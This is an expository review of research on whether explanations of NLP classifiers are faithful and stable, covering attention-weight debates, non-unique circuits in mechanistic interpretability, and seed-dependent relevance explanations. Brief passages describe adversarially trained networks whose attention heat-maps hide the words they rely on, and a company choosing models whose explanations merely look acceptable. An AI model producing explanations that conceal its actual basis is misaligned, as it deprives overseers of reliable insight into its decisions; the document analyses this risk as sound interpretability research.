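Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights for each text at random 100 times. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. One example is an IMDb review that calls the film "a waste of time." The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of the attention on "waste." The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

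In both sentiment datasets, the search often found weights whose distance from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. It mostly failed for hospital records that the network had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those records are enough to identify diabetes and the network has to attend to them.

Jain and Wallace conclude that an attention heat-map can mislead, since the words "waste" and "was" "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction. They allow that the search may sometimes find a second plausible explanation, in which case they would want the model to highlight all the plausible ones.

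### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raise two objections. One is that nobody had trained a model that would produce the altered weights. Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, after disconnecting the attention layer from the parameters that normally calculate its weights. This makes altered weights very easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and so 179 weights, which only have to add up to 1 and give the same final score. These two equations leave 177 directions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative.

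The other objection is that attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't dispute the correlation results, but they propose four tests of their own.

They first tested whether the classifiers need attention at all by training versions that had to weight all hidden states equally. F1 fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The difference was even smaller on two datasets of news texts, which they dropped, arguing that attention can't explain much in a network that doesn't need it. This also accounts for some of Jain and Wallace's results. If equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, it is not surprising that shuffled weights often do too.

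Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary when nobody deliberately alters them. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between ordinary training runs that Jain and Wallace's altered weights seem less remarkable.

The next test took attention weights from the recurrent network and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbors. If the weights identify informative words, they should help the simpler network. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

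| Source of the weights | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary network's attention weights were better than those the simpler network learned on its own. So they aren't arbitrary, and they contain some information about which words express sentiment.

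The adversarial network in the last row comes from the remaining test, which answers the objection that nobody had trained a rival. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while attending to different tokens, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

A larger $\lambda$ means that training rewards different attention more strongly. One set of parameters must produce these attention weights for the whole dataset, whereas Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text.

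| | F1 | Change in prediction (TVD) | Change in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, λ = 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb, λ = 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| SST, λ = 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST, λ = 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |

On both sentiment datasets, a rival network exists that attends to almost entirely different tokens and is just as accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter rightly emphasize that finding such a network was harder than searching for different attention weights one text at a time, which moved attention further while changing the predictions less.

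### Must an explanation be the only one?

The argument of Jain and Wallace's search experiment can be written like this:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights lead to almost the same prediction.
3. Therefore, attention weights do not faithfully explain the predictions for those texts.

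Wiegreffe and Pinter answer:

1. Altered weights amount to a rival explanation only if a trained model would produce them.
2. Jain and Wallace altered the weights of each text separately, and no trained model produced them.
3. Even a genuine rival would not make the original explanation false, because one prediction can have several explanations.
4. Therefore, the altered weights do not show that attention fails to explain the predictions.

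After Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their own adversary, it mattered much less how Jain and Wallace had found their weights. The remaining question is whether an explanation has to be the only one, and even on this the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this requirement for explanations that only have to be plausible, but they call it well defined for anyone who wants to know how inputs lead to outputs. They also agree that attention doesn't reveal this if a model can produce the same prediction with many different sets of weights.

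Exclusivity seems too strict even for faithful explanations. If a classifier uses both "superb" and "gorgeous" and would be equally confident with its attention on either word, the experiment would count against two true explanations. It does refute the stronger claim that the classifier called the review positive because of "superb" and that no other word would have been enough.

A prediction can have several true explanations, but that doesn't show that a given attention heat-map is one of them. To find out, one has to change what the model relies on and see whether the heat-map changes too. Jain and Wallace instead changed the heat-map and observed whether the prediction changed.

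The adversarial networks come closer to the right test, but their results have two possible interpretations. An adversary may rely on different words from the original network. The attention of both networks could then be faithful, and the results would undermine only the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Or the adversary may rely on much the same words but collect the information from the hidden states of other tokens, as in the example with "acting." In that case the heat-map changes even though the reasons stay the same, so attention is poor evidence of which words a network relies on.

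The results with the simpler network favor the second interpretation. The adversary for IMDb predicts sentiment with an F1 of 0.905, but its attention weights gave the simpler network an F1 of 0.700, well below the 0.863 for equal weights. The words it highlights evidently carry little information about sentiment on their own, so their hidden states probably contain information from elsewhere in the review. A more direct check would be to delete words from the same reviews and compare how the two networks' predictions change.

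Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for hiding its sources like this, and the ordinary network's attention did pick out useful words. But a heat-map can't show whether a network had ordinary training, so a company that wanted harmless-looking explanations could train an adversarial network to produce them.

Grimsley and colleagues, who examine the dispute as philosophers of science, argue that attention can't provide causal explanations at all. On the account of causation they use, an experiment has to be "surgical," meaning that it changes one factor and holds the other relevant ones constant. They argue that nobody can do this with attention because the weights depend on all the earlier layers. But Jain and Wallace did hold the hidden states constant, and under that condition the effect of a weight on the prediction is easy to calculate. The difficulty is getting from hidden states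 back to words. Grimsley and colleagues' better point, about the altered weights, is that an explanation isn't wrong merely because it is counterintuitive.

### Eighty-five circuits in a tiny network

Attention weights describe only one step of the calculation, while research on circuits tries to trace all of it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, along with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. In principle, tracing circuits could show which of two programs a network has implemented even when both always give the same result, which no analysis of inputs and outputs can do.

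Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets researchers' standards. They chose networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

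The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in both of the ways that researchers commonly use:

- **Starting from the network.** They tried every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and testing whether what remained still computed XOR perfectly. Eighty-five circuits did. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or," that fit its activity. There were 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
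- **Starting from a program.** They took two candidate programs and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, one replaces the activity of these neurons with their activity for another input, and checks that the output changes as the program predicts. Both programs passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

This result is stronger than the one about attention because the second method already includes an experimental intervention. Someone who tested only one of the programs would have found a perfect match and might not have tested any others.

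The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for the programs from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. These figures are minimums because the search left out the largest circuits.

But the totals exaggerate the number of different explanations. The search did not require circuits to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may be the same circuit with a few harmless extra connections. The classifier that needs any three of ten favorable words had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the smallest circuit would not leave just one explanation in their experiments, and that it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra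 neuron.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks. A network that only has to compute XOR has plenty of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A language model has far more to do but is also far larger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

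### Circuits that change with the data

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers estimate how important each connection is and keep the most important ones. They typically do this by replacing the information a connection carries with what it would have carried for an altered input. They test these methods on simple tasks. A popular one is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary."

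Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits depend on the examples. They drew 100 random samples from the same dataset, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index reaches 0.8.

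The settings of the method mattered even more. For one of the Llama models on a task about comparing years, six of the seven configurations tried produced circuits with nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but the similarity of these circuits to a typical one ranged from 1.00 down to 0.09. Their error alone gave no reason to prefer one over another.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. If circuits vary because the estimates are noisy, more data or a better method would help, but if several circuits are equally valid, even unlimited data would not. They can't fully separate the two in their experiments, although they found that a connection's importance varies between inputs even when calculated exactly.

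Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that some of the variation is noise. Their improved scoring method found circuits that were at least as stable across random samples as those found by the standard method, and often more stable. But it did not remove the effect of wording. They gave GPT-2 small a set of 1,000 sentences in which it had to choose a singular or plural verb, and found a circuit for each sentence. The sentences fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

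This seems to contradict Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who found a Jaccard index of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. But they averaged the importance of each connection over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between sentences, and they did not paraphrase the verb task.

Other methods also show that wording matters. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report that circuits for individual prompts in the task with the two names form distinct clusters, which identify the right name in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) runs the circuit for one variant of a task on another variant and reports that it often fails. Sometimes neither of two circuits works on the other's variant. Such failures are better evidence for different mechanisms than low overlap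 is, because they concern what the circuits do.

### Searching for a rival circuit

Variation between prompts is compatible with each prompt having one correct circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge this idea more directly in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one subnetwork of GPT-2 that performs a task, they search for another, with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Their search resembles Jain and Wallace's for different attention weights.

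For the task with the two names, Chen and colleagues found two subnetworks, one of 1,158 connections and one of 1,289. Each chose the right name every time, even with the rest of the network switched off. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

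They also prove, under certain assumptions, that we should expect such rivals. Every connection adds a little to the model's final score. A large network has so many possible combinations of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. The 179 attention weights of a film review allow many solutions for a similar reason. *The Dead Salmons* warns that the more candidate explanations there are, the more likely a spurious one will fit the data.

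Chen and colleagues think both subnetworks are active in GPT-2's normal operation, not merely backups, but one of their measurements makes this less clear. When they removed either subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names. Yet the remaining model still contained more than 90 percent of the other subnetwork, which had worked perfectly on its own. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the other subnetwork works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Both possibilities make the two subnetworks look less like independent mechanisms.

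There is more evidence of a common core. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every subnetwork, but these 11 alone gave over 90 percent accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7 percent. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, the search no longer found a subnetwork with more than 80 percent accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the task into two versions with the names in different orders. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, so none of them is essential on its own. But the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so the 4.1 percent figure is much less striking if a few shared connections account for most of the accuracy.

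### Different circuits, one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five language models.

Circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were usually larger. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index for circuits from different frequency groups was 0.37, close to the 0.39 for repeated searches within the same group. To see what the differences did, Makou and colleagues added the connections found only in one frequency group's circuit to the connections that all groups shared. The added connections helped the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, so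 they showed little specialization. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups provided at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy.

Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization." To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. These networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

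Many researchers take a shortcut when they test a circuit. They keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem to be a complete explanation because of connections it doesn't contain.

The copying task is extremely simple, and its rule is the same for rare and common words. So the result doesn't contradict *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, where circuits often failed on other variants. Researchers have to test case by case whether two circuits describe one mechanism or two, and running each circuit on the other's inputs is a better test than counting shared connections.

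Most of these researchers no longer expect a single circuit. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one valid realization among many, and Makou and colleagues think the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. This extends Wiegreffe and Pinter's position on attention to the whole network. The earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues describes a pragmatic version, which accepts several incompatible explanations as long as they help people predict or control the model.

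That standard is also hard to meet, because a circuit that controls the model's output on one sentence may not do so on the next. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another, and the model became more likely to produce a singular verb.

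## Two hundred copies of one classifier that explain the same text differently

A search for circuits starts from a trained network. But training involves random choices, and repeating it with different ones produces a different network. Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, describes discovering by accident that this can change explanations. While comparing two ways of training classifiers for French press articles, Bogaert reran the experiments with new random choices. Accuracy hardly changed, but the explainer ranked different words as the most relevant.

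Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), at UCLouvain in Belgium, studied this systematically in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. Their classifiers label press articles as news or opinion. They took 10,000 articles, half from each genre, from the website of the public broadcaster RTBF. They used 8,000 of these to fine-tune CamemBERT, a transformer that had already learned general patterns of French from a large collection of text. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new task.

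They did this 200 times with the same data, settings and pretrained network, changing only the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed determined the starting values of the small final layers they added for the task, the order of the articles, and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training by a standard technique called dropout.

### A hundred equally accurate models

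The 200 classifiers scored between 93.1 and 96.6 percent on 1,000 test articles. If one classifier is clearly better than another, there is a reason to prefer its explanations too, so Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues looked for a subset without significant differences in accuracy. They call such models equivalent. If $a$ and $b$ are the best and worst accuracies in the subset, $p$ is the average of the two, and $n$ is the number of test articles, they calculate

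$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

and count the difference as significant if $z$ exceeds 1.96. For all 200 models, $z$ is about 5. The 100 most accurate ones scored between 95.4 and 96.6 percent, so

$$z = \frac{0.012}{\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.04/1000}} \approx 1.94,$$

which is just under the limit.

Models that pass this test may still differ in performance by amounts too small to detect with 1,000 articles. With more test articles, smaller differences would become significant, and finding 100 equivalent models would require training more of them. Equivalent models can still label some articles differently, so the experiment compares explanations only for texts that all the models give the same label.

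### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The explainer in all the UCLouvain studies is layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backward through the network:

1. Run the text through the network and give the score for the predicted label a total relevance of 1.
2. Divide this relevance among the neurons of the last layer, in proportion to what each contributed to the score.
3. Divide each neuron's share in the same way among the neurons that fed into it, and continue layer by layer until the relevance reaches the tokens.
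4. If the tokenizer split a word into pieces, combine their scores into one score for the word.

Suppose two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a "positive" score, so they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. If two thirds of the first neuron's activity came from "superb" and one third from "gorgeous," these words get 0.5 and 0.25 from it. If the second neuron responded only to "gorgeous," that word also gets its full 0.25. Each word ends up with 0.5, and the total is still 1.

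Preserving the total is harder in some layers of a transformer, and researchers have proposed several rules for those layers. The UCLouvain studies use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that combines the attention weights of many layers with gradients. This version doesn't use sampling, so it always gives the same explanation for the same model and text. Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for the model and the explainer to find out which one makes SHAP explanations vary. With layer-wise relevance propagation, only the model can differ between runs.

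### How much the explanations differed

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues measured how much the explanations differed on two short news texts of 49 and 51 tokens. They joined the explanations from 50 of the models into one list of scores, did the same for another 50, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times with different groupings. The result is roughly the correlation between the explanations of two models picked at random, which would be 1 if the explanations were identical and about 0 if they were random.

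For the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. For the 100 models whose accuracies were closest together, where $z$ is only about 1.05, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.38. The low values therefore don't result from a borderline definition of equivalence. However, they vary greatly between the two texts, and two texts are too few to show what is typical.

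In one news article about a parliamentary motion, the classifiers from two seeds put most of the relevance on punctuation, quotation marks, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. A third put it on the political actors, such as "parties," "government" and "the European Union." All three correctly classified the article as news. A reader would probably find the third explanation the most sensible, but that doesn't make it more faithful than the others.

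### A simpler classifier with one explanation

For comparison, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on 19 features of an article's style, including its shares of adjectives, first-person pronouns, negations and quotation marks. Every training run reaches the same solution, so the explanation for a given article is always the same. But the model's accuracy was only 88.9 percent, and it scored 76.8 percent on articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, where the best CamemBERT classifier scored 90.5 percent.

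Its explanations are stable but incomplete. Two of the 19 features, vocabulary variety and average word length, describe the whole article, so a heat-map over single words can't show them.

The researchers then used the unstable explanations to improve the simple model. They averaged the relevance of each word over 1,000 articles for ten of the equivalent classifiers, and kept the words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five of them. Weekdays and reporting verbs stood out for news, and expressions such as "in short" and "imagine" for opinion. Nine new features based on such patterns raised accuracy on RTBF articles to 89.6 percent, which was not a significant improvement, and on *Le Soir* articles to 80.6 percent, which was. The *Le Soir* result is also more trustworthy, because the researchers had found the patterns in the RTBF test articles themselves. Classifiers that disagree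 about a single text can therefore still have enough in common, over many texts, to reveal real differences between the genres. (The lists also contained oddities of the data, such as "parking.")

### Correlation with the mean explanation

The later studies use a measure of stability from Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. They call it the mean correlation with mean explanation. One takes each model's explanation, correlates it with the average of all the others, and averages the results. If $a_s$ is the explanation from model $s$, $\bar{a}_{-s}$ is the average explanation from the other models, $m$ is the number of models and $r$ is the Pearson correlation, the measure is

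$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} r(a_s, \bar{a}_{-s}).$$

Here are invented scores from three models for four words of the film review:

| | superb | gorgeous | happily | the | Correlation with the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |

For model 1, the average of the other two explanations is (0.3, 0.45, 0.25, 0), and its correlation with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) is 0.61. The stability of the three explanations is (0.61 + 0.82 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.53.

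This is higher than the average correlation between pairs of these models, which is 0.44, because averaging cancels some of the differences between individual explanations. The gap grows with the number of models. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ and all the explanations have the same spread, the measure equals

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{m-1}}{\sqrt{1+(m-2)\rho}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ when there are many models. For 100 models, pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 become 0.38 and 0.64. A stability of 0.6 therefore still leaves a lot of disagreement between any two models.

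The measure also ignores absolute differences. If one model gave every word 0.2 more relevance, its correlations would stay the same. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert accept this weakness and recommend also plotting how each word's scores vary.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with training only the added final layers, which gave much more stable explanations. For one short text, the seven most relevant words for each of 100 models trained this second way all came from the same ten words. After ordinary fine-tuning, most words of the text were in the top seven for at least one model. Bogaert reports that the two kinds of training reached similar accuracy on two French classification tasks, so limiting what training can change may make explanations more stable without much loss of accuracy. It's less clear which of the three random choices matters most,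 because one seed controlled them all. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as an open question which sources of randomness make equally good models differ in what they base their decisions on.

### Forty-two readers and a hundred models

People also disagree about which words matter, as the film-review experiment showed, so low stability might be normal for this kind of explanation. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 French-speaking readers with 100 CamemBERT classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The readers labeled the openings of press articles as news or opinion and highlighted the words that led to their choice, using three colors to show how important each word was.

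The first 26 readers were journalism students, who annotated 60 texts. They all agreed on the label for only 16, and the researchers randomly chose ten of these, five from each genre, for another 16 readers with various occupations. Selecting texts this way removed most of the disagreement about labels, but six readers, who must all have come from the second group, called one of the news texts opinion.

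The readers agreed with one another more than the models did on the single most important word, but the gap shrank or reversed when the researchers counted every word. The models spread relevance over many words and agreed fairly well about the less important ones, while the readers marked only a few passages. For someone who wants to know the main reason for a prediction, the comparison on the most important word matters more.

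Readers were slightly more consistent on opinion texts, perhaps because these contain obvious signs of the writer's attitude, whereas the models' explanations were more stable for news. The researchers plot stability against the number of words included for four texts. It levels off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. By the formula above, these values correspond to correlations between pairs of models of very roughly 0.35 to 0.65 for news and 0.15 to 0.25 for opinion.

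Readers and models also often emphasized different kinds of words. In one opinion text, readers highlighted evaluative verbs such as "mock" and "retaliate," while the models gave more relevance to connectives such as "however" and "because" and to the first and last tokens of sentences.

The models also split over the label of a text that all 42 readers found to be clearly opinion. Only 43 models called it opinion, and 57 called it news. The models that chose news gave most relevance to a quoted sentence and the verb that introduces it. Those that chose opinion gave most to "raison," from an expression meaning "to be right to," which was also the readers' top choice. Apart from the first two tokens of the text, the two groups' most relevant words hardly overlapped. The models had similar accuracy and were nearly unanimous on the other nine texts, but the label of this one depended on the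 seed.

Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues then converted the models' scores into the four levels the readers had used (three colors and blank). They did this in two ways, either dividing the scale into equal parts or choosing the cutoffs so that each level contained as many words as in the readers' annotations. Both methods made the models' agreement pattern look more like the readers', because agreement on the top word rose while agreement on all the words fell.

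They warn that coarser scores can inflate similarity by creating ties. Suppose one model scores "superb" 0.80 and "gorgeous" 0.78, and another reverses those scores, so the models disagree about which word is most important. If the scores are grouped into four equal levels, both words fall into the highest level in both explanations, and the disagreement disappears although neither model has changed. The more humanlike heat-maps may still be easier to read, but they are not evidence that the models reason more like people.

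### A task with only one cue

A press article gives a classifier many possible cues, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will use. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) built a task with only one cue. They collected 10,000 ten-word English sentences, which contain the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, the English counterpart of CamemBERT, with 200 different seeds and kept 100 equivalent models, all of which classified every test sentence correctly.

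Stability was almost perfect, and only the name received high relevance. This is good evidence about the explainer, because the researchers knew which word the models had to use. When they shuffled the words within each sentence and trained new models, stability fell slightly but significantly for 79 of the 80 texts tested. The names were as informative as before, so a lack of evidence in the text cannot have caused the drop. The researchers suspect that the networks retained small, irrelevant relations between words and that the explainer reported them.

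In another version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so a sentence belonged to the second class only because "John" was absent. Layer-wise relevance propagation can't show this, since it can give relevance only to words in the text. The stability across the 100 models was still about 0.7, whereas highlighting words at random would give a stability near 0. The models tended to give more relevance to the beginning and end of the sentence and to the words around the replacement.

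A stability of 0.7 is higher than the 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion articles, although none of the highlighted words here can be the true reason. The figures aren't strictly comparable because these sentences are much shorter than the articles. Still, explanations from separately trained models can agree substantially even when they omit the true reason.

### Is ambiguity the cause?

Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. The models separated news from opinion in press articles with about 96 percent accuracy, and sorted abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8 percent accuracy. Explanations were more stable for the abstracts. The researchers suggest this is because astrophysics and mathematics have clearly different vocabularies, while recognizing an opinion article requires attention to how words relate to each other.

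The tasks differ in more than ambiguity, so ambiguity may not be the cause of the unstable explanations. The abstracts average 148 tokens and the press articles 339. The abstracts are in English and the articles in French, so the models started from different pretrained networks. Loncour and colleagues mention length and language as possible causes.

In an earlier thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) compares the press articles with positive and negative reviews from AlloCiné, a French film website, which removes the difference in language. Loncour concludes that the difficulty of a task is "decoupled" from the stability of its explanations, whereas Bogaert concludes from the abstracts and articles that difficulty can matter. Loncour also finds that text length affects stability, which makes the comparison with the shorter abstracts harder to interpret.

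Explanations can be unstable even when readers agree on the label. The 26 students agreed on all ten texts in the comparison with readers, yet the models' explanations still varied. If human ambiguity were the main cause, one would also expect the models to be less stable on the genre that readers find less clear, but they were less stable on opinion, where readers agreed slightly more.

Redundant cues remain a plausible cause, since different copies of a classifier could learn to rely on different ones. The John/James task fits this idea because it has one cue and almost no variation, but it is also much simpler than the other tasks in every other way. Loncour proposes studying how the number of strong markers affects stability. One could add a second word that always appears with "John." If some copies then relied on the name and others on the new word, while the length, language and difficulty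 stayed the same, redundancy would be the obvious explanation.

### Whether one model's explanation is enough

Whether explaining a single model is enough depends on what someone wants to learn, though Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient and may be arbitrary. Suppose a newspaper uses the classifier that highlighted political actors in the article about the motion, and an editor asks why it called the article news. If the explanation is faithful, it answers the editor's question. What 99 other classifiers would have relied on doesn't matter here, because the newspaper doesn't use them.

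A linguist might instead conclude from the same heat-map that mentions of political actors make the article recognizable as news. The other copies count against this conclusion. If 40 of 100 equivalent models relied mainly on political actors, a randomly chosen model would have only a 40 percent chance of doing so, even if the explanation of each model were perfectly faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. Even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce, and so do actions based on it, such as editing the model or advising someone how to get a different decision. The paper proposes training models whose explanations all use the same fixed set of concepts. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but two models could still rely on different concepts from the set.

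This assumes that the explanations are faithful, and some of the variation may come from explanations that aren't. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A score for each word may be too simple a format for a network that uses relations between words, in which case small internal differences between models could produce large differences in the scores. The John/James task shows that the explainer can find a single decisive word, but not that it can correctly score the many cues in a press article.

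The correlation of 0.15 doesn't show whether the models differ or the explainer causes the disagreement, but editing the article about the motion might. One copy would lose its quotation marks and conjunctions, and another its mentions of political actors. If the models that highlighted punctuation lost confidence mainly on the first copy, and the other model mainly on the second, the models would differ. If all of them reacted alike, the explainer would be the more likely source of the disagreement. Redundant cues in the text could hide some of these effects, though.

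Repeating the experiments with other explainers would also help. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that changing the explainer reversed the order of three chest X-ray classifiers ranked by the stability of their explanations. The UCLouvain results all come from one method, so they can't show that CamemBERT is unstable under every explainer.

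Some researchers require explainers to satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two models that give the same output for every possible input should get the same explanation. The UCLouvain results don't violate this requirement, because the models have similar accuracy and agree on the selected texts but gave different outputs for the text that split them 43 to 57. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues also cite the objection that different algorithms can arrive at the same answer, like the four-line sentiment classifier and its equivalent that checks for more words. Those two programs should get the same explanation of how the score depends on the words, but different explanations of the steps they take.

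### Arbitrary explanations in court

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues propose that, as a minimum requirement, anyone relying on one model's explanation should first check that the distribution of explanations across equivalent models is sufficiently different from uniform. If every possible explanation were equally likely, choosing one over another would be completely arbitrary.

This requirement is very easy to meet. Even a correlation of 0.15 between models suggests that some explanations are more likely than others. The sentences without "John" meet it easily, with a stability of 0.7, although their explanations omit the real reason. The requirement can also fail when every explanation is true. If a review had ten favorable words and ten classifiers each relied on a different one, a faithful explainer would give ten equally common explanations. Each would be correct about its own classifier,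 and the arbitrary choice would be which classifier to use.

Their courtroom example has the same ambiguity. They imagine an automated judgment that comes with many explanations. These look very different to a person, but the algorithm gives no reason to prefer any one of them. Giving the defendant only one would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded plausible, and they find this incompatible with the requirement that people be able to understand a judgment. They would be less worried if the explanations formed a few groups that matched different plausible readings of the law.

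A court that used one model could still give the defendant a faithful account of that model's decision. The defendant might reasonably object that the court had no good reason to choose this model over 99 others, but even a perfect explanation would not answer that objection, because it is about the choice of model. The objection is much stronger when the models disagree about the verdict, as the copies of the classifier did about the label of one text. The courtroom example excludes this case by assuming that the judgment stays the same.

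A company that wants to appear fair could train 100 equivalent models and use the one whose heat-maps look most acceptable. This could be useful if the explanations are faithful, because the company would select a model that relies on acceptable words. Otherwise, it would select a model whose heat-maps hide the words it really relies on.

### Distinct groups or a continuous range?

The variation would be easier to report if the explanations fell into a few distinct groups. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) reports such groups for models trained on tables of numbers. One dataset has 30 measurements for each of 569 breast tumors, and the task is to tell malignant tumors from benign ones. Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regressions on the same split of the data into training and test cases, used SHAP to measure how important each feature was to each model, and grouped the results with a standard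 clustering algorithm. The explanations fell into two groups, covering 663 and 337 models, and the models in both groups were about 96 percent accurate. Nine other splits also gave two groups each.

These differences came from the strength of regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, which Bensmail varied from 0.01 to 100. When it stayed at 1, all the explanations formed a single group. Unlike at UCLouvain, the seed did not cause the differences, because logistic regression has only one solution for given data and settings. *EvoXplain* therefore shows how explanations depend on a setting that developers choose, which matters in practice but differs from the effect of chance.

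The clustering may also exaggerate how distinct the groups are. Before clustering, the method subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and scales the result to a length of 1. Suppose ten explanations are evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 10. Their average is 5.5, so this step moves five to −1 and five to +1. A clustering algorithm then finds two perfect groups. Bensmail's explanations for the tumor data lie along a smooth curve, so something similar could have happened.

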